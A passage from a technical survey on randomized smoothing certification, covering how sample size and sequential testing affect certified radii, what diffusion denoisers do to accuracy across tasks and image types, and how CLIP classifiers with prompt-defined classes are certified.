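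A better confidence bound can raise the ceiling slightly. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary when p_A is close to 1. The bound is at most α^(1/N), so if p_A is above that value, the chance of error is zero instead of the permitted 0.1%. Voráček's version uses one extra random number to interpolate between neighbouring vote counts, which makes the chance of error exactly α. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the median draw raises the ceiling only from 3.20σ to 3.23σ. One draw in a thousand gives a unanimous vote an unlimited radius, which a cautious user may not want.

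### How the average radius shrinks

Most images do not get a unanimous vote, so the ceiling alone does not show what a smaller sample costs across a dataset. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derived an approximate law for the average. Going from unlimited samples to N multiplies the average radius by about

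1 − 1.64 × z/√N

Here z is Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), or 3.29 at α = 0.001. (The certificate's bound is one-sided, which would make z 3.09, so the law is a little pessimistic on this point.)

The derivation starts by treating the vote count as normally distributed. The lower bound on p_A is then about p_A − z × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/N). Putting this into the radius formula and keeping only the largest correction gives a relative loss of z/√N times a factor that depends on p_A alone. The noise level cancels out. Seferis and colleagues found the factor to be nearly constant, at about 1.64, for p_A above 0.8. Every image then loses roughly the same percentage of its radius, and so does the average. (The number has nothing to do with the familiar 1.64 from tables of the normal distribution.)

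The law therefore assumes that nearly all inputs have a high p_A. The original theorem assumed that p_A was spread evenly between some value of at least 0.8 and 1. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lowered the 0.8 limit to 0.7 and dropped the requirement of an even spread. But the factor varies more with p_A than either version suggests. Computed directly from the normal distribution, it is about 2.5 at p_A = 0.7, 1.7 at 0.8, 1.3 at 0.9, 1.6 at 0.99 and 3.0 at 0.999. A factor of 1.64 is a reasonable middle value for most images, but it understates the loss for the most stable ones, whose radii the ceiling limits.

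The law gives 46% of the ideal radius with 100 samples (1 − 1.64 × 3.29/10) and 95% with 10,000. Cutting the samples from 10,000 to 100 should therefore keep about 49% of the certified radius. Seferis and colleagues tested the law on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers at four noise levels. The table gives the average radius as a share of its value at 10,000 samples.

| Noise samples | Predicted by the law | Measured on CIFAR-10 |
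|---|---|---|
| 25 | below zero | 22–24% |
| 50 | 25% | 38–41% |
| 100 | 49% | 51–55% |
| 250 | 70% | 65–72% |
| 500 | 80% | 73–80% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 81–87% |

The law fails for very small samples, where the normal approximation breaks down, and slightly overestimates the radius at 1,000 samples. On ImageNet, 100 samples gave 44% to 49% of the radius obtained with the largest sample size, and 1,000 gave 70% to 82%. The paper's table lists that largest size as 10,000, but its text gives 100,000. In later tests, the vision-language model LLaVA lost radius at a similar rate as the sample size fell.

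For one-shot denoising on ImageNet, cutting the number of samples from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the cost of 1,000 certificates from $129 to about $1.30. Using another 100 samples to pick the candidate answer would double that. Whether half the average radius is enough depends on the radius a user needs. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.75 with 100 samples, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 falls to zero.

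A small sample can also show whether a larger one is worth drawing. Seferis and colleagues suggest inferring p_A from the radius found with a few samples, then using it to predict the radius that many more would give. If even unlimited sampling would fall short of the target radius, the user can stop sampling.

### Stopping once the question is settled

Many users only need to know whether the radius reaches some fixed value r, which means checking whether p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). For a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.841. If the model always gives the same answer, 40 votes are enough to show that p_A is above the threshold. If the leading answer gets only 30% of the votes, a small sample is enough to rule out certification at that radius. Only images with p_A close to the threshold need a large sample, because the number of votes needed grows about fourfold when the distance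 to the threshold halves.

Certification usually uses a fixed 100,000 noise samples, even when far fewer would be enough. In Voráček's example, an image has a true probability of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, and 1,000 samples would put the chance of a wrong decision at about two in a billion.

The certificate is invalid if the procedure saves samples by recomputing the bound after every batch and stopping as soon as the bound clears the threshold. The Clopper–Pearson bound has a 0.1% chance of being too high when the procedure computes it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each further check adds another chance of error. An image with p_A slightly below the threshold will have lucky runs of votes, and a procedure that stops during one of them issues a false certificate. If the checks continue long enough, the chance of this approaches 100% as p_A approaches the threshold.

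Adding samples after a disappointing result causes the same problem. A user who draws 100,000 samples, just misses the threshold and then draws more has already used the whole allowed failure probability on the first test. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies the behaviour of controlled systems over time, gives the general rule that the user must either fix the event to be certified independently of the samples or use bounds that hold for all candidate events at once.

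One valid way to test repeatedly is to divide α among the tests. Horváth and colleagues (2022) test with 100 samples, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and allow each test a failure probability of α/4. However, these sample sizes are far apart, so an image that needs 1,200 samples gets 10,000.

Voráček uses confidence sequences, which give a bound after every sample such that all the bounds are correct together with probability at least 1 − α. One version computes a new bound each time the number of samples has grown by a set factor, such as two. The error probability allowed for each bound shrinks from α/2 to α/6 to α/12 and so on, so the total never exceeds α however long the sampling continues.

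The other version imagines a gambler who bets on each vote. Each possible value p of the top-class probability has its own game, with odds that are fair if p is the true value. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying the opening stake by 1,000. Once the winnings in the game for p reach that level, the procedure can rule out p with α = 0.001. After the leading answer has won H of t votes, the gambler puts a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the next bet on it. The bets are the same in every game, so one pass through the votes is enough to compute all the winnings, and the values of p that are not ruled out form an interval. In the example with a threshold of 0.841, this method needs 55 unanimous votes instead of 40 because it allows stopping at any time.

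Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, measuring the average number of samples each needed to decide whether an image was certifiably robust at a given radius. The second set of rows shows results from the same experiment with a retrained model.

| Model and method | Radius 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, four fixed looks | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| First model, shrinking allowances | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
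| First model, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained model, four fixed looks | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained model, shrinking allowances | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained model, betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

Betting needed 1.7 to 3.7 times fewer samples than the four fixed looks for the first model and 1.2 to 1.9 times fewer for the retrained one, so the saving depends heavily on how many images lie near the threshold. Even the highest sample count in the table is less than a twentieth of the usual 100,000. At the smallest radius, running times fell by less than sample counts did. The first model's time fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds per image.

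These savings apply to a yes-or-no question. Measuring p_A precisely still takes many samples. The betting method needed about 47,000 samples on average to narrow the interval for p_A to a width of 0.02, and about 200,000 for a width of 0.01.

The classifiers in these tests had no denoiser, but the statistics depend only on the votes, so the method works unchanged when a denoiser is added. If an ImageNet system needed about 2,200 samples per image, one-shot denoising on an A800 would take about 50 seconds instead of 232. An operator would have to set a maximum sample size, because an image exactly at the threshold may never be decided. Stopping early also makes it harder to keep a GPU busy with one image. Voráček solves this by filling each batch with noisy copies of several undecided images.

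### Matching the sample size to the image

The best way to allocate samples is different when the aim is the largest possible radius for each image. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) first draw a pilot sample of 1% of the maximum, or 1,000 noisy copies when the maximum is 100,000. They use the pilot to get a rough interval for p_A, then use a precomputed table to find the smallest sample that would keep the radius within a chosen distance, such as 0.05, of what the full 100,000 would certify.

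This method gives the most samples to the most stable images, because a larger sample increases their radii the most. A test for a fixed radius does the opposite, since it needs few samples to decide such images. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two images start with 50,000 samples each. Moving 15,000 samples from the image with p_A = 0.51 to the one with p_A = 0.99 reduces the first image's radius by 0.002 and increases the second's by 0.003.

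On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, the method cut certification time from 962 minutes to 250, using an average of 26,000 samples per image. The average radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got exactly 26,000 samples. Certified accuracy was slightly lower at small radii; at 0.5, for example, it was 36.8% instead of 37.2%. At radius 3.5 it was 13.4% instead of zero, because 26,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.46, even if every vote agrees.

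The ceiling also appears in the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25. With a maximum of 100,000 samples, certified accuracy was 38.8% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. Raising the maximum to 500,000 lifts the ceiling to 1.05, but the permitted loss of 0.05 reduces the largest certifiable radius to just under 1.0, so certified accuracy at 1.0 was still zero.

The published procedure has a statistical flaw. It uses the pilot votes to pick the candidate answer and set the sample size, then includes them in the final count and applies the ordinary bound as if the size had been fixed in advance. The effect is probably minor because the pilot is a small part of most samples, but the usual proof does not cover this procedure. Drawing a fresh sample for the final count would restore the guarantee and take at most 1,000 more samples per image, or about 4% of the average in the ImageNet test.

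### The failure probability over many certificates

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. A user who tries to certify 1,000 images at α = 0.001 can expect up to one false certificate, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 63%. A false certificate has a radius larger than the true p_A supports. The excess is usually small, and an attacker can exploit it only if an altered image within the stated radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer.

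The limit of one expected error per 1,000 applies to all certification attempts, including those that end in abstention. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet test, 131 of 1,000 images had a certified radius of at least 3.0. If the one expected error fell in that group, the group's error rate would be about 0.8%, compared with 0.1% across all 1,000 images.

Errors at this rate hardly affect a reported certified accuracy. One false certificate in 1,000 changes the figure by 0.1 percentage points, while a result near 71% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of test images. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because some certificates may be false, and found the difference from a strict lower bound negligible when α is small.

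An operator who relies on every certificate can ask for a stronger guarantee. Setting α to 0.000001 for each of 1,000 images keeps the chance of any error among them below 0.1%. With 10,000 samples at σ = 0.25, this lowers the ceiling on the certified radius from 0.80 to 0.75. Keeping the old ceiling takes twice as many samples, because the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of 1/α. For a million images, the same overall guarantee and ceiling take three times the original number of samples.

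Certifying an image ten times at α = 0.1% and keeping the largest radius raises the chance of a false certificate to as much as 1%. Using α/10 for each run keeps that chance at or below 0.1%.

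## What denoising does to accuracy across tasks and kinds of image

Drawing more noise samples gives a more precise estimate of the top-class probability, p_A, but cannot raise it. That probability depends on how much of the original image remains after noising and denoising, and on whether the model can use what remains. This dependence matters most for plug-in certification, which adds a denoiser and a vote around a model without retraining it, so the model cannot adapt to denoised images.

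A poor denoiser lowers accuracy and shrinks the radius, but it never makes a certificate false, because the theorem holds for any base classifier. The votes on badly denoised images are usually split among several answers. Sometimes most of them go to the same wrong answer, which the procedure may then certify as stable. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) measured both outcomes for one-shot denoising on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. On 43.8% of test images no answer received more than half the votes, and on another 7.6% a wrong answer did.

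In an extreme case, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues (*PromptSmooth*) smoothed a classifier for nine types of colon tissue without a denoiser. Its certified accuracy was 11.0% at every radius from 1.0 to 1.5, about what a model would score by naming the same class for every image. Such a model's certificates would be valid but useless, since its predictions don't depend on the image.

### Blur and invented detail

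A diffusion model learns to estimate clean images with the smallest possible squared error. When noise is strong, many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, and their average has the smallest expected error. If the fur on a dog could run in several directions, the average shows smooth fur. One-shot denoising returns this average, so its images are blurry.

The full reverse process makes the same kind of estimate at each step, blends it with the current noisy image and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. After many steps, it produces one sharp image out of the many possible ones. But each addition of noise erases a little more of the original, and the model fills the gap with detail typical of its training images. In examples from Carlini and colleagues at σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising gave mostly faithful but blurry pictures, while the full process gave realistic pictures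 of something else. They suggest that the full process moves part of the classification into the denoiser, because filling in a picture requires determining what it shows.

The harm seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. The deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, had its largest advantage over one-shot denoising at σ = 1.0, where it raised a standard classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%. With a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset, accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 54.0%. No sampler can recover information that the noise has destroyed, so the gain must come from putting what is left in a form the classifier handles better. The transformer had less to gain because it was already more accurate on one-shot images. This test used only tiny images and did not compute certificates.

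### The mismatch with training images

Even a faithful denoised image contains the denoiser's error, so it differs from the clean photographs in a classifier's training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, using both L2 distance and a measure of how different two images look, and found that the difference grows with the noise level.

Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on images that they had noised at random and denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise seldom produces the denoiser's most misleading errors, and they train on those instead. Their objective is to find classifier weights that minimise the average, over labelled training images, of

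max over noise ε of [ −log f_y(denoised image given ε) ]

Here f_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label y. The method can't search all possible noise, so it draws a random noise pattern, denoises the noisy image and computes the classifier's loss. It then traces the loss back through the denoiser and shifts the noise in the direction that increases the loss. The classifier trains on the resulting image with its correct label, while the denoiser stays fixed. One shift per image was enough in most of the experiments.

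They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on misleading noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

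On MNIST at radius 1.25, the three figures were 89.0%, 89.8% and 92.0%. In the 100-image ImageNet test at radius 1.5, they were 40%, 49% and 56%.

Most of the CIFAR-10 improvement at radius 1.0 comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and the search for misleading noise adds a few points. The unchanged classifier certified only half as many images at that radius as the best fine-tuned one. Both used the same denoiser, so its output kept enough information to certify the additional images, but the classifier had to be trained on denoised images to use it.

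Classifiers pretrained on large datasets appear to lose less accuracy from denoising. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4% for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, but only from 32.1% to 35.5% for the pretrained transformer.

The main attraction of plug-in certification is that it leaves the classifier unchanged, so Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model instead. They train it to produce denoised images that the classifier labels correctly. When two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label, they train it to make the labels differ, so that the vote is more likely to end in an abstention than in a confident error. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.6% to 53.3%, compared with 52.7% from fine-tuning the classifier. The gains are small, probably because the classifier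 was again a large pretrained transformer. The method needs labelled images and access to the classifier's internals during training.

### Tasks other than classification

Many systems use a pretrained image model for more than naming the main object. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested one-shot denoising on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. They trained a small output network for each of four tasks: classifying objects, labelling every pixel (segmentation), finding other photographs of the same building, and estimating the distance to each part of a room. The denoiser was the ImageNet diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used.

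The experiments used two timesteps of the diffusion model, corresponding to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0. The table gives results for the largest of three DINOv2 models on unattacked images.

| Task and measure | No denoising | σ ≈ 0.02 | σ ≈ 1.0 | Relative loss at σ ≈ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 | 14% |
| Segmentation, overlap with true regions (%) | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 | 18% |
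| Building retrieval, average precision (%) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 | 25% |
| Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 57% |

Classification suffers least, so accuracies from ImageNet give too favourable a picture of what denoising leaves for other tasks. Larger models did not escape the problem, since the smallest one lost 15%, 23%, 27% and 44% on the same four tasks. (The paper puts the largest loss outside depth estimation at 33%, but its own results show at most 27%.)

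Blur alone does not explain these losses. When Belousov and colleagues applied an ordinary blur filter instead of noise and denoising, the smallest model's classification accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 94.5% and its segmentation score from 79.3% to 76.1%. At the high noise level, whole objects can disappear. In one example, the boat was missing from the denoised picture and the segmentation map was empty.

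The study also tested attacks on the models. At the low noise level, denoising weakened some attacks, but others still worked, and attacks that took the denoiser into account did better. At the high level, no attack did much more damage than denoising alone. These results are consistent with the certificates because the attacks could reach an L2 norm of about 4.6, while 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius below 0.1 at the low noise level and about 3.8 at the high one.

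The experiments are limited as evidence about certification because Belousov and colleagues computed no votes or certificates, and a vote over many copies might recover some accuracy. They also did not test σ = 0.25 or 0.5, where certified accuracy on ImageNet is highest, so the accuracy losses at those noise levels remain unmeasured for retrieval and depth.

A majority vote does not suit depth estimates because they are numbers. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) describes an alternative, median smoothing, which takes the median of the outputs over the noisy copies. The paper notes that adding a denoiser to median smoothing improved accuracy in object detection.

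### Certified segmentation

Segmentation has the most direct evidence of any task beyond whole-image classification, because researchers have computed certificates for it. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023), Laousy, Araujo and colleagues put the ImageNet denoiser in front of unchanged segmentation networks. They used a voting scheme published by Fischer and colleagues in 2021, which takes a separate vote for each pixel.

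The scheme fixes the radius in advance and abstains on pixels it cannot certify at that radius, because otherwise the least stable pixel would limit the radius for the whole picture. A pixel passes if its leading class provably has a probability above 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.67σ. A correction for testing many pixels at once keeps the chance of any false certificate in the picture at 0.1%.

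The table compares two systems on 100 images each from Cityscapes (street scenes) and Pascal-Context (varied photographs). One system combines the denoiser with a large vision transformer. The other, from Fischer and colleagues, has no denoiser and uses a network trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25. The figures are percentages of pixels, and the top row shows accuracy without smoothing.

| σ | Radius | Denoiser, Cityscapes: correct / abstained | Denoiser, Pascal-Context: correct / abstained | No denoiser, Cityscapes: correct | No denoiser, Pascal-Context: correct |
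|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 94 / 0 | 85 / 0 | 91 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 77 / 24 | 67 / 28 | 88 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 65 / 36 | 54 / 40 | 34 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 47 / 53 | 28 / 62 | 6 | 8 |

The denoiser clearly helps at the two higher noise levels, but at σ = 0.25 the noise-trained network was still better on street scenes. The denoiser doesn't account for all of the improvement on Pascal-Context, because the transformer is also a stronger network than the one it was compared with.

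On street scenes, almost every pixel that the denoised system fails to certify correctly is an abstention rather than a wrong label. This is partly because Laousy and colleagues used only 100 noise samples. A Cityscapes image has two million pixels, and after correcting for testing that many at once, a pixel is certified only if about 98 of the 100 samples give it the same label. A pixel whose leading class has a true probability of 0.9 would usually fail this test, even though 0.9 is well above the 0.75 threshold. Using more samples would certify more pixels without changing the denoiser.

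Running the full reverse process made the results worse at every noise level. At σ = 1.0 on Pascal-Context, the share of correct pixels fell from 28% to 14%. In one picture, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared, and the furniture changed shape.

The denoiser's resolution reduces accuracy further. It accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the system has to shrink a street scene of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels before denoising and enlarge it afterwards. At σ = 0.25, a smaller segmentation network labelled 58% of pixels correctly when it received the denoised images at full size, and 78% when it received them at 256 by 512, close to the denoiser's resolution.

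### Medical scans

Cityscapes and Pascal-Context consist of photographs, as does ImageNet, so medical scans are a harder test for a denoiser trained on ImageNet. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used the same denoiser and voting scheme on chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows one network's scores on chest X-rays.

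| σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The system can still segment large organs under the strongest noise, although the denoiser was trained on ordinary photographs. At that noise level, it mostly fails to segment the clavicles, which are thin. The scores exclude pixels on which the system abstained, up to 12% of them here, so they somewhat overstate accuracy.

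Accuracy also depends on which network receives the denoised images. On another set of chest X-rays at σ = 1.0, two networks segmented the lungs with Dice scores of 0.89 and 0.90, while a third scored 0.04. The denoised images evidently still showed the lungs, but the third network could not segment them. An operator therefore has to test each combination of denoiser and model.

Outlining an organ is also easier than diagnosing a disease. Hussein and colleagues compared an off-the-shelf diffusion denoiser with denoisers trained for the purpose, both used with medical classifiers. On slides of colon tissue, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41.0% with the diffusion model and 31.0% with the purpose-trained denoisers. On a two-class COVID X-ray test, the diffusion model reached 6.0% at the same radius, compared with 45.8%.

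The 45.8% may not be a real success, however. That system classified only 50.2% of images correctly without an attack, so it may have given nearly every X-ray the same answer. On pneumonia X-rays, which have three classes, both denoisers did badly, at 12.0% and 9.4%. The comparison does not include the classifier's accuracy on these X-rays without noise, so it is hard to say how much of the failure is due to denoising.

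### Text, charts and screenshots

A general-purpose system must also read text in images. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on how denoising affects this. It tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and runs the reverse diffusion process once, without a vote or a certificate. The table gives the accuracy of two vision-language models on unattacked images. VQAv2 asks general questions about photographs, and TextVQA asks questions that require reading text in them.

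| Model and test | No denoising | DiffPure | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 10% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 37.1 | 20.9 | 44% |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 7% |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.8 | 13.6 | 43% |

Denoising reduces accuracy several times more on reading text in images than on general questions. The noise was probably equivalent to a σ of about 0.13, half the lowest level that Carlini and colleagues used for certification. Fu and colleagues also tested their own method, which usually adds less noise, and LLaVA scored 28.3 on TextVQA. Both methods take many denoising steps and may invent letters, so one-shot denoising could give different results. The blurred letters from one-shot denoising may be no easier to read than invented ones, and no published test appears to compare the two.

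No published work seems to have tested denoised smoothing on scanned documents, charts or screenshots either. The results on clavicles and street signs suggest that current denoisers would handle thin strokes and small labels poorly. An image 256 pixels high is too small for a full page of print even without added noise, because 50 lines of text would have only about five pixels each.

The noise itself may be less of an obstacle. Black text differs from white paper by almost the full brightness range, which is four times the noise's standard deviation at σ = 0.25. A denoiser trained on documents might therefore keep text legible at noise levels where one trained on photographs does not, provided the resolution is high enough for clear letters.

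## Certifying CLIP-style classifiers whose classes are set by prompts

An ImageNet classifier assigns each image to one of the classes its developers fixed during training. With CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, the user writes the list of classes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions.

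To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a picture of a ship" or "a picture of a truck". The text encoder turns the prompts into embeddings u₁ to u_K, and the image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding v. The predicted class is the class i with the largest dot product u_i · v. Researchers call this a zero-shot classifier because it needs no training examples of the classes.

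### Why new prompts need a new certificate

A certificate applies to one fixed base classifier, here the image encoder together with a set of prompts. Changing the prompts can change the answers on the same noisy copies, and therefore p_A. Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and the image shows a husky. If the classes are "dog" and "cat", "dog" might win on 99% of the copies, which gives a radius of 0.58 before allowing for sampling error. If the classes are "husky" and "malamute", "husky" might win on only 60%, and the radius falls to 0.06.

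Rewording the prompts can also change p_A, even when the classes stay the same. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used the 80 templates that OpenAI published for ImageNet, which put the same thousand class names into different phrases. They compared the templates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Even between templates with a similarity above 0.98, p_A for the same image often differed widely. A user therefore can't assume that a certificate carries over to prompts that mean almost the same thing.

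### CLIP with and without a denoiser

CLIP recognises noisy images poorly, as do most models trained on clean ones. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Choi, Jeong and colleagues measured how much a denoiser helps. They used a small version of CLIP that classifies 58.2% of ImageNet images correctly without smoothing, and attempted to certify about 500 images with 10,000 noise samples each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

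| In front of CLIP | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 0.5, radius 0 | σ = 0.5, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet diffusion model | 49.8 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| Text-to-image model | 50.8 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 17.6 |
| Text-to-image model, both networks adapted | 53.4 | 34.2 | 46.0 | 20.6 |

CLIP is nearly useless at σ = 0.5 without a denoiser. Adding one preserves most of its accuracy on unattacked images, but its margins are smaller than a conventional classifier's. With the unadapted text-to-image model as the denoiser, CLIP's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 51% of its original accuracy. A ResNet-50 with the same denoiser keeps 63%, for a certified accuracy of 47.0%.

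The second row uses Carlini and colleagues' denoiser, which was trained only on ImageNet. Users can prompt CLIP with any class, so Choi and colleagues wanted a denoiser with a broader range. They chose DeepFloyd-IF, which generates a small picture from text and then enlarges it in stages. Better-known generators such as Stable Diffusion don't fit the method because they remove noise from a compressed version of the image, while smoothing adds noise to the pixels.

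Choi and colleagues used the stage that enlarges pictures from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels, reasoning that it would tend to reconstruct an image instead of inventing one. This stage normally receives the noisy large picture and an enlarged copy of the small one. They gave it the same noisy image for both inputs, with an empty text prompt, and ran it once. The timestep given for the second input has to be 1.8 times the true one, probably because this input is normally blurrier and the higher timestep makes the network ignore fine detail. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 29.6% with this adjustment and 25.2% with the true timestep.

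The broader denoiser does about as well on ImageNet as the one trained on ImageNet, since differences of one or two points are within the sampling error for 500 images. On eight other datasets, including pets, food, cars and textures, the adapted system's certified accuracy averaged 44.5% at radius 0.5 and 31.4% at radius 1.0, while unsmoothed CLIP averages 70.3% without an attack. A version of CLIP that Mao and colleagues retrained to resist attacks averaged 36.8% under a real attack of size 0.5. A stronger attack could lower that figure, whereas the 44.5% is a certified minimum.

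Certified accuracy was much lower on specialised images. At radius 0.5, it was 11.0% on satellite photographs, 5.8% on skin lesions and 4.3% on diseased crops. CLIP itself is only 42.6%, 27.3% and 20.9% accurate on these, respectively. The smoothed system still classified 39.0% of the satellite photographs correctly, so most of its correct answers had too narrow a margin to certify at 0.5.

### Two scales for the radius

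Nirala and colleagues also smoothed CLIP without a denoiser. Their noise levels have similar values to the ones above, but the noise is much weaker because they add it after CLIP's preprocessing. This preprocessing subtracts an average colour from the image and then divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is 0.269 for red, 0.261 for green and 0.276 for blue. The division makes every change almost four times as large, so noise added in this normalized space is equivalent to noise only slightly more than a quarter as large on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1.

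Multiplying a normalized radius by the smallest of the three spreads, 0.261, gives a radius in ordinary pixel values that is certain to hold. A normalized radius of 0.5 therefore becomes about 0.13. Noise at a normalized σ of 0.25 is about 0.07 in pixel values, roughly a quarter of the lowest level in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

Enlarging a small image inflates the radius further. CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image must be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones, so the L2 norm of a change grows by a factor of about 7, the square root of 49. The radius of 0.13 on the enlarged image is equivalent to about 0.02 on the original.

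In their appendix, Nirala and colleagues repeat the ImageNet test with noise in ordinary pixel space and describe the resulting certification of CLIP as very limited. They also compare CLIP with ResNet-101 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and find that CLIP is about as accurate on clean images but less robust, even though its radii are measured on the more favorable scale.

### Borrowing a certificate from similar prompts

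Nirala and colleagues aimed to compute certificates for new prompts faster without changing the certificates themselves. Their approach, Open Vocabulary Certification, has three versions.

The first version adapts incremental randomized smoothing, a method that Ugare and colleagues published in 2023 for compressed networks. Compressing a certified network usually changes its answer on less than 1% of noisy copies. Their method stores the random seeds from the original certification, recreates some of the same noisy copies, and counts how often the two networks disagree. From that count it computes an upper bound ζ on the true rate of disagreement. The compressed network must give the original answer with a probability of at least p_A − ζ, so its radius is

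σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ)

Estimating a small disagreement rate takes far fewer samples than estimating p_A from scratch. If the original lower bound on p_A is 0.99 and the networks disagree on 20 of 10,000 noisy copies, the upper bound ζ on the disagreement rate is about 0.004 at a failure probability of 0.001. At σ = 0.25, the radius then falls only from 0.58 to 0.55. The total failure probability is the sum of the failure probabilities of the two bounds.

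With CLIP, the new prompts take the place of the compressed network. Nirala and colleagues treated 70 of the 80 ImageNet templates as known and the other 10 as new. Similar wording did not reliably predict similar answers, so they match templates separately for each image. The procedure runs the new prompts on 10,000 noisy copies of the image and finds the known template whose stored answers agree best. If the new prompts and that template disagree on less than 1% of the copies, the procedure reuses the template's certificate. Otherwise it certifies from scratch with 100,000 copies.

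The table shows how much faster this was on ImageNet than certifying every image from scratch, for two of CLIP's image encoders. The second column gives Nirala and colleagues' noise levels converted to ordinary pixel values, and the third gives the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes could certify.

| Normalized σ | Ordinary σ | Largest ordinary radius | Speed-up, ResNet-50 encoder | Speed-up, ViT-B/32 encoder |
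|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.68 | 2.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

At a normalized σ of 0.25, only about 30% of images had a close enough match. Stronger noise makes CLIP's predictions less consistent, so matches become rarer, and in the last row the search takes about as much time as it saves, or more. Only that row uses noise as strong as in most work on denoised smoothing. A denoiser would make the predictions more consistent and might make matches more common, but the next version makes the search unnecessary.

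The published procedure also uses the same 10,000 copies to pick the best of 70 templates and to bound that template's disagreement, which makes the bound too optimistic. Dividing the failure probabilities among all 70 templates would fix this but make the radii slightly smaller.

### Caching the embeddings

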